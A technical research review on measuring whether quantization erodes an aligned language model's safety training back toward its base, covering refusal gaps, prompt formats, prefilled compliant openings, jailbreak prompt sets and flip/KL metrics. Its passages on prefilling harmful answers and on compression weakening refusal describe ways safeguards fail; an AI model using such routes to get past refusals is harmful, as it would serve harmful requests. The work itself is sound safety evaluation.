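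Both measures also compare Q(A) with the unquantized base. That makes little difference for DeepSeek-V3, but quantizing a base released at 16 bits would introduce its own rounding error. The measures would mix that error with the fine-tuning change, and might show a badly damaged update even where Q(A) and Q(B) differed by nearly the right amount. A study of convergence should compare the change from B to A with the change from Q(B) to Q(A).

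### Other reasons weights don't settle behaviour

The arithmetic so far has assumed that A and B use the same steps, but a quantizer normally computes them separately for each model. If fine-tuning raises the largest weight in a block from 0.70 to 0.71, the 4-bit step grows from 0.100 to about 0.101. Every stored integer might stay the same, but every nonzero weight in the block would change by about 1.4% when the software converts it back. A researcher who compares only the integers would miss this change, so it is safer to compare the weights the model runs with.

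Quantizers that use sample text complicate the comparison further. With GPTQ, one weight that crosses a rounding boundary can change how later ones round. AWQ's scales depend on the inputs to each layer, which can differ between A and B. Two almost equal models can therefore end up further apart than plain rounding would leave them.

Even a large overlap in weights is a poor guide to how much behaviour will return. Sadhu and colleagues tested unlearning on four-choice questions about hazardous biology, and accuracy recovered by only about 5 to 7 percentage points at 4 bits. Multiple-choice accuracy and word-for-word recitation are very different tests, so this doesn't contradict the Harry Potter results. It does mean that neither a weight comparison nor the recovery of one behaviour can reliably predict the recovery of another. Measuring overlap is useful for explaining a change in refusals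 once a researcher has found one.

### Keeping only one bit of the change

A fine-tune can survive very crude compression if the base stays intact. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, subtracted the base weights from the fine-tuned weights and kept only the sign of each difference, plus one number per matrix for the average size of the changes:

compressed model = B + scale × sign(A − B)

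They then adjusted the scales to make the compressed model's predictions match the fine-tuned model's on a small sample of ordinary web text. On TruthfulQA, Llama-2-7B scored 38.96, its chat version 45.32 and the compressed version 44.95. This method does not round the base, so Q(B) is B and the retained gap is 0.94. Before the adjustment, the retained gap was only 0.34, so the result depends heavily on the scales. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) also found that small errors in the scale could hurt performance sharply.

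Ordinary 4-bit quantization can lose more of a fine-tuning change than BitDelta does, even though it keeps four times as many bits. Ordinary quantization divides up the range of the whole weight, and its error can be hundreds of times larger than the change. BitDelta uses its one bit on the change itself, so the error is about as large as the change and the direction mostly survives. If the changes follow a bell curve, keeping only their signs leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.8, roughly twice the best figure in the Delta-Aware Quantization table.

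Compression can remove some of the behaviour a fine-tune added. In *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned aligned chat models on harmful examples, then compressed the resulting change in weights to one bit. In Llama-2-7B-chat, this cut the measured safety damage by up to 66%. The compressed model had moved part of the way back to its parent, which was safer than the fine-tuned model.

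### Drifting back through more training

The idea that aligned models tend to revert toward their pretraining behaviour, called elasticity, comes from a different kind of experiment. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned aligned models again on a small amount of new data. Performance dropped quickly at first, then more slowly once the models were close to their pretraining behaviour. More deeply aligned models reverted faster, and the effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

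Their explanation is that if the pretraining data is k times as large as the alignment data, a little extra training on something else should worsen the model's fit to the alignment data roughly k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this to choose training examples, and suggests that the examples that conflict most with the aligned model's predictions do the most to push it back toward the base model.

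None of this applies directly to quantization, because the disturbance in the theory is an additional training set, and rounding a model's weights to the nearest levels involves no training. GPTQ and AWQ use sample text, but they use no information about the base model and include nothing that would steer the weights toward it.

The two processes can still occur in the same build, because developers sometimes train a quantized model further to recover lost accuracy. If such a build refuses less than A, either the rounding or the extra training could be responsible. Testing the quantized model before and after the extra training would separate their effects.

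## Where an aligned model differs from its base: choosing prompts and prompt format

The retained gap can only be measured on prompts where A and B behave differently at full precision. All four models also have to receive those prompts in a format that each can handle. Both requirements are harder to meet than they seem, because aligned models agree with their bases on most tokens, and base models refuse some harmful requests without any safety training.

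### Where in a reply the two models differ

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared an aligned model with its base token by token. They had the aligned model respond to 1,000 instructions greedily, always adding the most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same instruction and the reply so far, then checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's token.

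The aligned model's token was the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that ranked lower included many stylistic ones, such as "However" and "Thank", but also "cannot", "sorry" and the beginning of "apologize". The difference also shrank quickly, and soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's tokens ranked, on average, within the base model's top five.

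Token agreement is a poor test of convergence. A and B agree on more than three-quarters of tokens before quantization, so 80% agreement between Q(A) and Q(B) would be almost no evidence of a return to the base. The few tokens that turn a reply into a refusal also barely affect an average over the whole reply.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, made a similar comparison on harmful requests. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 write a harmful answer to each of the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, they then computed the KL divergence between the base and aligned versions' predictions at each position in those answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

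Lin and colleagues compared the aligned and base models along the aligned model's own replies, while Qi and colleagues used answers that an aligned model would almost never write. In both cases the difference between the models fades as the text goes on, which is fairly good evidence that it is concentrated near the start. But the researchers supplied the earlier tokens in both experiments, and a base model that writes its own opening might produce an entirely different reply.

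Qi and colleagues also measured how much that opening affects harmfulness by having GPT-4 judge the models' replies to the 330 instructions, first when the models wrote freely and then when the researchers prefilled an apology.

| Start of the reply | Llama-2-7B base | Llama-2-7B aligned | Gemma-7B base | Gemma-7B aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 68.6% | 0% | 85.4% | 2.1% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 0% | 14.1% | 0% |
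| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |

Adding five words for the base models nearly closed the gap between their rate of harmful replies and that of the aligned models, which had been 69 percentage points for Llama and 83 for Gemma. Prefilling the opening of a harmful answer also narrowed the gap by raising the aligned models' rate, which rose from near zero to over 50% as the prefilled part grew longer.

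A test of refusal should therefore let all four models write their own first words. Prefilling a compliant opening tests how well a model recovers from a bad start, and quantization can affect refusal and recovery differently. When Kaya prefilled eight tokens of a compliant reply, the judge labelled 24.2% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, compared with 18.0% for the original. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B, which had complied with fewer jailbreaks without a prefill, showed no shift.

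Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2023 and early 2024, which refused very uniformly. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies on HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that 72% of 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o were identical, but that newer models vary their wording and give reasons. A measure that uses only the first token or two will probably work less well on newer models.

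Training can also push the difference deeper into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens at each position in 200 unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 under standard preference training and 9.0 under a staged training schedule. Shallow alignment is therefore common but not inevitable, so a researcher should check where A and B differ in the pair being tested before relying on the opening tokens.

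An opening that looks neutral can also affect whether a model refuses. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned models on safety replies that gave reasons, and in one version began every reply with "Thank you for asking!" The models trained on that version refused harmless requests more often, perhaps because they had learned to associate the phrase with refusing. Two models that open with the same polite words may still give quite different replies.

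### Base models also refuse

*Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues, found that base models often refuse harmful requests. The researchers gave 100 such requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and their chat versions, and counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a common refusal phrase. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models 90%. The post's summary reports that both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not simply failing to engage.

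Those averages give an alignment gap in refusal of 42 points, about half the 80 points in the earlier invented example. The same error in the difference between Q(A) and Q(B) therefore changes the retained gap about twice as much.

The smaller gap also changes what a complete return to the base would look like. Suppose quantization leaves the base at 48%. If Q(A) refuses 69% of harmful requests, half the gap is gone. If it refuses 48%, the whole gap is gone, even though the model still refuses nearly half of the harmful requests. If it refuses only 10%, the retained gap is −0.9, and it would be wrong to say the model had "reverted to its base", because it refuses far less than its base does.

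It is still unclear why base models refuse requests. They may have learned to do so from ChatGPT's replies, which have spread across the web since late 2022. Readers of the post pointed out other possible causes: Qwen2's developers included synthetic text and instruction data in pretraining, and Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of it. However, LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests even though its training data predates ChatGPT. Its refusals were blunter than its chat version's, and steering it towards refusal often produced what the researchers call incompetent refusals, in which the model claims not to understand or not to know how. A count of refusal phrases would include "Sorry, I don't know how to do that", although safety training is meant to teach a different kind of refusal.

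Kissane and colleagues also compared each model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests and took the average difference as a "refusal direction". Adding this direction to the base models' activations raised their refusal rates above 88%, and removing it from the Qwen and Gemma bases nearly eliminated refusals. A direction taken from the chat version also worked in the base. In those two models, fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already built. Removing the direction did not stop the LLaMA 1 base model from refusing. If fine-tuning often works by strengthening existing mechanisms, quantization could plausibly weaken refusal gradually, although nobody ran these experiments on quantized copies of the base models.

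### The same request in different formats

A chat model receives each request inside a chat template, which uses fixed text and special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The base model may not have been trained on those markers, but it may ramble instead of answering if given only a plain question. The researcher therefore has to choose a format, and that choice can affect the output more than the fine-tuning does.

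A follow-up to *Base LLMs refuse too* by one of its authors tested Pythia-12B, an older base model trained on a public dataset. With a short prompt that labelled the turns "User" and "Assistant", the model refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. When the prompt also opened with a description of a polite and helpful AI assistant, it refused 100%. Changing the prompt alone therefore raised the refusal rate by 87 percentage points, twice the average gap between the base and chat models.

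Giving every model the aligned model's chat template is closest to what users run, and it keeps the cues that A learned to respond to. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests those cues matter a good deal. It inserted the marker for the assistant's turn partway through a reply and found that the model's internal state at that marker separated harmful from harmless content much more clearly than its state at the reply's latest token did. However, a base model may not give usable replies with this template. The Gemma 2 9B base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense with the Gemma template, so Kissane and colleagues changed the template slightly. The Qwen 1.5 base model had no trouble with the Qwen template.

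A plain layout, with "User:" before the request and "Assistant:" after it, is easier for most base models. It measures how the models continue an ordinary written conversation. But it removes the markers from A, which may make A refuse less. The word "assistant" also hints at how the speaker will behave. As one reader of the post remarked, a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a speaker described as a henchman.

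A few worked examples make the base's replies even more orderly and can nearly close the gap with the aligned model. Lin and colleagues gave base models three fixed examples and a set of instructions, and by their ratings the replies matched or beat those of some aligned models. The examples included safety disclaimers that the base models could copy. A prompt like this measures what the base can do after being shown how. Kissane and colleagues removed the opening instructions from LLaMA 1's prompt for this reason.

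Some studies give each model its usual format. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) has models complete a decision after a dialogue. Its main comparison uses plain text for the base model and the chat template for the aligned model. It then swaps the formats as a control and tries 14 rewordings. Using each model's usual format is a sensible way to compare models as people use them, but not to test convergence. Even if quantization erased every trace of the fine-tuning, so that Q(A) and Q(B) had identical weights, they would still behave differently when one received a template and the other plain text, and the retained gap would not be zero.

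All four models need exactly the same input tokens, and small differences are easy to introduce by accident. For example, Llama's template inserts the date, so Kaya kept the date constant. When moving to a second program, Kaya also sent the prompts as token IDs instead of text. It would make sense to run the whole comparison twice, once with the chat template and once with a plain layout, and to decide beforehand which is the main test. If Q(A) and Q(B) converge in only one format, the claim should name that format.

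Quantization may damage a model's handling of the chat format itself. Park, Kim and Lee (2026) claim in the subtitle of *Quantization Breaks the Format* that weight compression undermines chat-format safety. According to Kaya, they prefilled the assistant's turn in GGUF builds with the beginnings of compliant replies, and found that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. General damage would also be expected in small models at 2 bits, so those failures alone don't distinguish a return to the base model from collapse. The test also can't show whether the same builds would have refused if they had started their own replies, because the prefilled words replace the model's opening.

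Instructions about the answer's format can also remove a gap. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to reply with only a letter sharply reduced its measured tendency to refuse, wherever the instruction appeared in the prompt, but describing the item as a multiple-choice question did not. If A stops refusing because of the instruction, it may look like B before any rounding. Prompt format can also affect accuracy. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), applying the chat template lowered the accuracy of all six models on 200 mathematics questions, though the wording stayed the same.

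### A mix of prompts

No single kind of request covers refusal, honesty and harmful compliance. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) uses a fairly broad mix of harmful requests, jailbreaks, questions about popular falsehoods and a test of social bias. It compares each quantized model with the same model at 16 bits, or at the highest precision available, and uses "base model" to mean whichever model was quantized. A test of whether quantization moves an aligned model toward its base can use the same mix of prompts, but it also has to include the pretrained model as a comparison.

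| Kind of prompt | Possible source | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | HEx-PHI, Do-Not-Answer | Finding large losses of refusal |
| Borderline | RefusalBench | Finding smaller shifts |
| Harmless but alarming in wording | XSTest | Measuring over-refusal |
| Jailbreak-style, both harmful and harmless | WildJailbreak | Testing refusal under pressure |
| Honesty | TruthfulQA | Measuring a separate alignment gap |
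| Neutral | Everyday requests | Checking that replies are coherent |

The plainly harmful requests should be worded without disguise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Do-Not-Answer* page describes a set of 939 such requests, which researchers gave directly to six models, including Llama-2-7B-chat.

Borderline requests are harder to compare with harmless ones, because a change in topic or phrasing can affect refusals as much as a change in risk. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups its biology prompts in threes that keep the task the same and vary only the risk, from benign through borderline to dual-use (useful for both research and harm). It has 141 prompts in 47 of these groups, plus 15 that every model should refuse. Those 15 are worth adding to any prompt set, since a build that answers them has a problem regardless of how it handles the other prompts.

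XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as asking how to kill a process on a computer. Jailbreak-style requests wrap their real content, which may be harmful or harmless, in something like a story or a role for the model to play. Quantization can affect over-refusal differently on the two kinds of harmless prompt. In Kaya's tests, 4-bit rounding hardly changed how often Llama-3.2-3B refused XSTest's safe prompts (a fall of 0.4 points), but raised its refusals of harmless jailbreak-style requests by 5.7 points. Qwen3-4B's refusals rose by 1.2 points on XSTest's safe prompts and fell by 8.6 points on the harmless jailbreak-style requests.

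Whether these sets give a usable alignment gap depends on the base model. Kaya's chat models refused 17% to 26% of XSTest's safe prompts at 16 bits, but Kaya had no base models to compare them with. Kissane and colleagues found no gap on ordinary harmless requests. Prompts without a gap are still worth including because they can reveal new refusals or broken replies. But they can't contribute to a retained gap, so combining them with the harmful requests in one score would dilute the result.

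### Floors and ceilings

A rate near 0% or 100% can hide a large change. The aligned Llama-2-7B gave no harmful replies on HEx-PHI, so no quantized version could score better. A quantized version could also become much less inclined to refuse without any of its replies changing, if the original model was inclined strongly enough. Kaya saw a similar effect with Qwen2.5-3B, where the 4-bit build's shift towards harmful replies was clear after two or eight prefilled tokens but smaller with none, a setting in which the 16-bit model almost never complied.

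These limits can distort the retained gap even when quantization affects both models in the same way. Suppose A refuses 99% of a set of requests and B refuses 50%, and quantization cuts each model's odds of refusing to a tenth. A's odds fall from 99:1 to 9.9:1, so Q(A) still refuses about 91%. B's odds fall from 1:1 to 0.1:1, so Q(B) refuses about 9%. The gap grows from 49 points to 82, a retained gap of 1.67, although quantization hasn't strengthened A's alignment. A's refusal rate fell less than B's because it started near 100%, where the same proportional change in odds changes the rate less.

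Including requests that A refuses 60% or 80% of the time, as well as ones it always refuses, helps, as does reporting results for the two kinds separately. A difference in log-odds would undo the distortion in this example, but it has no finite value when a refusal rate is 0% or 100%, where the distortion is worst. Another option is to measure how strongly a model prefers its chosen token, provided that this token determines whether the model refuses.

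### Choosing prompts because the models differed

An easy way to get a large gap between A and B is to run both on many harmful requests, then test the quantized models only on the requests that A refused and B did not. This becomes risky if the replies from that first run are kept along with the prompts.

In a hypothetical set of 400 requests, model A always refuses 160 that model B never refuses. On the other 240, each model refuses at random half the time. Over the whole set, A refuses 70% and B 30%, a gap of 40 points.

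The researcher now keeps the requests that A refused and B didn't. These include all 160 clear cases and, by chance, about 60 of the undecided ones. In those same replies, A refuses 100% of these roughly 220 requests and B refuses none. Now suppose quantization doesn't change either model's behaviour, and the researcher collects new replies from Q(A) and Q(B).

| Replies to the 220 selected requests | Aligned model refuses | Base model refuses | Gap |
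|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, the replies used for selection | 220 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 100 points |
| Q(A) and Q(B), new replies | 190 (86%) | 30 (14%) | 73 points |
| A and B, new replies | 190 (86%) | 30 (14%) | 73 points |

Comparing the first two rows gives a retained gap of 0.73. The aligned model and its base seem to have moved towards each other only because the chance results on the undecided requests didn't repeat, an effect called regression to the mean. With new replies from all four models, the retained gap is 1, which is the correct value. The 73-point gap still describes only the selected requests, so it shouldn't be reported as the gap in the full set, which is 40 points.

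New replies help only if they can differ from the old ones, and under greedy decoding they may not. When Kaya reran 100 prompts on the same 16-bit weights, every reply was the same as before, yet the 8-bit builds matched the original's text on only 7% to 35% of prompts. A borderline request would therefore get the same label from A each time, even if it first got that label by chance, and perhaps a different one from Q(A). A researcher who wants fresh replies has to sample them at random, using one batch to select the prompts and another to measure the gap.

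The alternative is to measure on held-out prompts. One set of prompts is used to find the topics and styles on which A and B differ. The measurement then uses a second set with the same topics and styles, and includes every prompt in it regardless of how the models respond. This also works with greedy decoding.

Choosing a model or a prompt set because it showed a large effect introduces the same bias. On Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts, 4-bit quantization appeared to make Llama-3.2-3B comply less often and Qwen3-4B more often, by similar amounts. On 400 new prompts, Llama's drop replicated, but Qwen3-4B's rise was only 3.8 points and was not significant after Kaya corrected for the number of tests.

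## Flips and KL divergence: distances that accuracy hides

Once the prompts are fixed, the researcher needs to measure how far apart two models are. An overall rate can hide changes in individual answers, so *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) proposed that anyone who compresses a language model should report KL divergence and these changes, called flips, as well as accuracy.

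### Many answers change while accuracy barely moves

The team mostly tested chat versions of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and Yi (6 and 34 billion). They quantized the models to 8 and 4 bits with common tools, including GPTQ, AWQ and the bitsandbytes library, and compared each quantized model with its 16-bit original. In the main comparison, across seven tests, all six quantization schemes stayed within 2 points of the original's accuracy, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only 8-bit GPTQ changed almost no answers. Answers flipped more often on harder tests. With 4-bit bitsandbytes, 8% to 16% flipped on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and 3% to 6% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning.

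Dutta and colleagues count a flip only when an answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the MMLU figures by about 43%. For refusals, it makes more sense to count every change of label, since a model that switches from refusing to rambling has changed even though both replies are harmless.

The gains and losses nearly cancel because models are less confident in their wrong answers, so quantization changes those answers more often. Otherwise, losses would usually exceed gains, since a model usually has more right answers than wrong ones, and a wrong answer to a four-option question has only about a one in three chance of becoming right when it changes. Dutta and colleagues measured the margin, here the probability of the model's best option minus that of its second best. For the 70B Llama on MMLU, it averaged 0.76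 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. The 4-bit bitsandbytes build changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

Suppose a model with those rates of change gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. It loses 30 right answers and changes 53 wrong ones. If 40% of those 53 become right, it gains 21 right answers. Accuracy falls by only 0.9 points, although 51 questions have flipped.

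Changes for the better and for the worse can almost cancel out, but they don't always. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, quantized reward models, which score replies and are often used to train other models. At 4 bits, a model with a billion parameters changed 119 of its 2,985 choices between pairs of replies. Of these, 60 became wrong and 59 became right, so its accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points. In a smaller model with another 4-bit format, 265 choices became wrong and 101 became right.

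With refusals, we have less reason to expect flips in opposite directions to cancel out. If A refuses 90% of harmful requests, its compliant answers would have to flip nine times as often as its refusals to keep the refusal rate steady. In Kaya's jailbreak test of the 4-bit Llama, about four in five flips went in the same direction.

Dutta and colleagues also tested longer replies with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of ten. The 70B Llama scored 7.43 at 16 bits and between 6.80 and 7.23 in its six quantized builds. However, one quantized build of the 13B Llama scored 0.35 higher than its original, which the team attributed to noise in GPT-4's scoring. Noise of that size could also explain much of the 70B model's drop, because all six comparisons use the same 16-bit score, which may have been high by chance. The replies are more persuasive evidence of a decline.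 When asked to start every sentence with an A, the 4-bit model wrote a jumble of sentences and capitalised the second word in each. The team picked its ten published examples from about 30 with similar problems, so the examples don't show how often such failures occur.

The same team also saw flips in pretrained models without chat training. They compared each quantized model only with its own unquantized original, so their results don't show whether the chat models moved toward their base models.

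### Four measures and a worked example

Let p(i) be the probability that one model gives to outcome i, and q(i) the probability that the other gives. The outcomes can be next tokens or labels such as "refuse" and "comply". Four measures are in common use:

- KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) × ln(p(i) / q(i))
- Total variation = ½ × Σ |p(i) − q(i)|
- Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ × KL(p‖m) + ½ × KL(q‖m), where m is the average of p and q
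- Flip rate = prompts on which the two models get different labels / all prompts

KL divergence is zero when the distributions match and has no upper limit. It grows quickly when q gives very little probability to something that is likely under p. Total variation is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, and it runs from 0 to 1. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, so it is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

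For example, A might refuse one harmful request with probability 90%, while Q(A) refuses it with probability 60%. On a second harmful request, A might refuse with probability 55% and Q(A) with probability 45%.

| Measure | 90% against 60% | 55% against 45% |
|---|---|---|
| KL(A‖Q(A)) | 0.226 | 0.020 |
| KL(Q(A)‖A) | 0.311 | 0.020 |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.063 | 0.005 |
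| Does the likelier outcome change? | No | Yes |

The first request has eleven times the KL divergence of the second, but only the second flips if each model always gives its more likely outcome. Counting flips would miss a large loss of confidence on the first request, and averaging KL would give little weight to the second, where a user would notice the change.

If the models sample their replies at random, single replies are hard to compare. On the first request, one reply from A and one from Q(A) would get different labels 42% of the time, but two replies from A would also get different labels 18% of the time. On the second request, the corresponding figures are 50.5% and 49.5%, so nearly all the disagreement comes from sampling. Drawing many replies from each model and comparing how often each refuses is better.

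### First token, fixed reply or whole reply

Comparing the models' predictions for the first token takes little compute, and aligned models differ most from their bases in the early tokens. But the same first token can begin either a refusal or a compliant answer, as "I" does in "I can't" and "I can". Two models can also begin with different tokens and both refuse. If A nearly always opens with "I'm sorry" and Q(A) with "Sorry", the total variation at the first token is close to 1.

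Another option, called teacher forcing, is to give both models the same prompt and reply and compare their predictions at every position. This needs no judge and has no sampling noise, but each model predicts the next token from the reference reply instead of from its own earlier tokens. A model that would have started with "Sure" gets the reference's "Sorry" instead, and its later predictions may look normal. Averaging over a long reply also dilutes early differences. If the KL divergence is 2 at the first token and 0.01 at each of the next 99, the average is only 0.03, so the first few positions are worth reporting separately.

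Which replies are scored matters as much as which measure is used. The KL divergence between two models over whole replies is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over replies written by the first model in the formula, so KL(A‖Q(A)) requires A's replies and KL(Q(A)‖A) requires Q(A)'s. If A always refuses, scoring only its replies leaves out any harmful answer that Q(A) might have written. With two reference models, a reasonable approach is to collect replies from both A and B, score all four models on both sets, and keep the results separate.

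In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) had the uncompressed model generate most of the reference replies by choosing the most likely token at each step. Base models tend to loop when they generate text this way, so Felicio scored them on Wikipedia passages instead.

Another compromise can be to save storage by keeping only the likeliest tokens. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) calculate that one full prediction from a Qwen model with 248,320 possible tokens takes about 485 KB, while the 60 likeliest tokens take 480 bytes. In their shortened version of KL, a token in the reference's top 60 that is missing from the other model's top 60 gets a fixed log-probability of −10. This should rarely matter for a close copy. Between A and B, though, the missing tokens could include the ones that begin a refusal,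 and the result would then depend on the arbitrary choice of −10. Felicio avoids this problem by keeping the reference's 64 likeliest tokens and grouping the rest into one category.

Labelling the full replies that each model generates freely is the slowest method, but the only one that measures what a user would get. Token-level measures help find and explain small changes.

### Weakly held decisions flip first

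A margin can be a difference in probability, as in Dutta and colleagues' work, or a difference in score or log-probability. In each case, quantization adds an error to the margin, and the decision flips if the error is large enough to carry the margin past zero. Shewale and colleagues treat that error as bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ. A decision with margin m then flips with probability

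chance of a flip = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In rounding to the nearest level, each bit removed roughly doubles the step and so the noise. Here is what two such doublings do to a narrow margin and a wide one:

| Noise (σ) | Margin of 0.5 | Margin of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% flip | Practically none |
| 1 | 31% flip | 0.003% flip |
| 2 | 40% flip | 2.3% flip |

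The reward models fit this picture fairly well. In all 30 combinations of model and quantizer, at least 89% of flips were on choices with margins below 2σ. Smaller models made a larger share of their choices in that range (24.9% at 0.6 billion parameters, 7.0% at 8 billion), which helps explain why they flipped more. The formula somewhat overestimated the total number of flips every time.

It did worse with chat models that judged which of two replies was better. For one of them it predicted 23.6% flips, but the observed rate was 37.6%, including flips at margins of 3σ to 5σ, where there should have been almost none. A chat model deciding whether to refuse is probably more like these judges than like a reward model, so I would trust the predicted order, in which decisions with narrow margins flip first, more than the exact rate.

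Quantization can flip even decisions that the original model made with high confidence. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested models that choose between set options. The original was less than 70% confident in its top option on 16.3% of the questions, but these accounted for 90% of the flips in a Q4_K_M build and all of the flips in an 8-bit one. However, a different 4-bit build flipped 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident. That share is tiny, but with refusals, a few confident failures could matter more than many borderline ones.

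Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, uses margins to explain why some behaviours survive compression better than others. Builds of Qwen3.6-27B refused about 98% of plainly harmful requests at every compression level, down to about 1.1 bits per weight, but included unprompted stereotypes in roughly a quarter of their open-ended answers. Ferrara argues that refusal has a wide margin because safety training rewards it directly, while the margin for avoiding stereotypes in open-ended writing is narrow because the model was never directly trained to do so.

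The explanation is plausible, but Ferrara inferred the margins from the results and did not measure them. It is also uncertain how much the narrow behaviour degraded. The rate of stereotypes rose from 4.2% in the 4-bit build to 7.8% in the 1-bit build according to one judge, but only from 23.8% to 26.6% according to an independent judge. On a second benchmark, both judges found a clear rise between the 4-bit and 2-bit builds.

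### Shrinking margins and shifting margins

Random noise pushes margins both ways, but quantization may also change them systematically. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, describe a proposal from *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), who fitted a straight line to the margins of 16 models:

new margin ≈ c × old margin + b

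If c is below 1, every margin shrinks. Shrinking alone never flips a decision, because half of a positive margin is still positive, but it makes decisions easier for noise to flip. If b is not zero, every margin shifts in the same direction, so all the flips this causes go that way. If the margin measures the preference for refusing, a negative b would turn weak refusals into compliance.

*HiFA4* (2026) found smaller margins after 4-bit quantization of the attention calculation, even on questions that every version answered correctly. Khan and Tiwari tested a small model that picks from named options and found that its margins shifted rather than shrank. The straight line predicted flip rates to within 1.1 points after quantization, but it missed by up to 9 points for other kinds of compression, such as deleting layers. Quantizing their model to 4 bits flipped 21.4% of its decisions on unfamiliar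 questions, compared with 4.3% on familiar ones.

Neither pattern is a return to the base model. Suppose A's margin for refusing over complying is 4 on each of two requests, while B's is −3 on one, which favors complying, and 2 on the other.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's margin | 4 | 4 |
| B's margin | −3 | 2 |
| A's margin after shrinking by half | 2 | 2 |
| A's margin after moving halfway to B | 0.5 | 3 |

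Shrinkage affects both requests in the same way, while the effect of a return to the base depends on B's response to each one. A researcher with the margins of all four models could therefore check whether the change from A to Q(A) is larger on requests where B disagrees more strongly with A.

### Estimating flips from a divergence

Published comparisons often give a KL divergence but no flip count, so it would be useful to convert one into the other. Felicio tried this with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models, using teacher forcing and counting a flip whenever the most likely next token changed. The flip rate was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of copies between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore meant that roughly 4% of next tokens changed.

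KL is harder to convert into a flip rate. A small disturbance changes margins in proportion to its size but raises KL in proportion to the square of its size, so the flip rate grows roughly with the square root of KL. The ratio of the flip rate to that square root ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across models and texts, so at a KL of 0.01, between 1.3% and 5.7% of tokens could flip.

The multiplier varies mainly because KL is an average. Suppose 100 tokens have an average KL of 0.01. If one token has a KL of 1 and the rest have a KL of 0, at most one token can flip. If every token has a KL of 0.01, any token with a narrow margin could flip.

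KL still works well for ranking builds of one model on one set of text. Among pairs of builds whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, ranking by KL gave the wrong order only 0.2% of the time. Across different models and texts, the error rose to 10.8%, compared with 1.3% for total variation. KL figures from different papers are therefore a poor guide to which build changed more.

Felicio's near-equality also has limits. The ratio fell to 0.91 on code for one new model, and Khan and Tiwari found that the near-equality held for rounding but not for deleting layers. Felicio lists fine-tuning as untested, and A and B differ by fine-tuning, so the ratio may hold between A and Q(A) but fail between A and B. Counting flips directly is safer, and anyone running this comparison already has the four models needed to do it.

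### How much changed, and in which direction

Even an exact flip count doesn't show whether the changes were good or bad. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from the same small Gemma model. They were matched for KL and had nearly the same flip rate, but one lowered the model's score on school mathematics by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

Nikolić and colleagues separate the two questions with a simple identity. Let N be the number of prompts, V the number that flip between right and wrong, and f the share of those flips that are improvements. Then

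new score = old score + V × (2f − 1) / N

With 40 flips on 400 prompts, the score stays the same if half the flips are improvements, rises by 10 points if all are, and falls by 10 if none are. The volume V limits how far the score can move, and f determines the direction.

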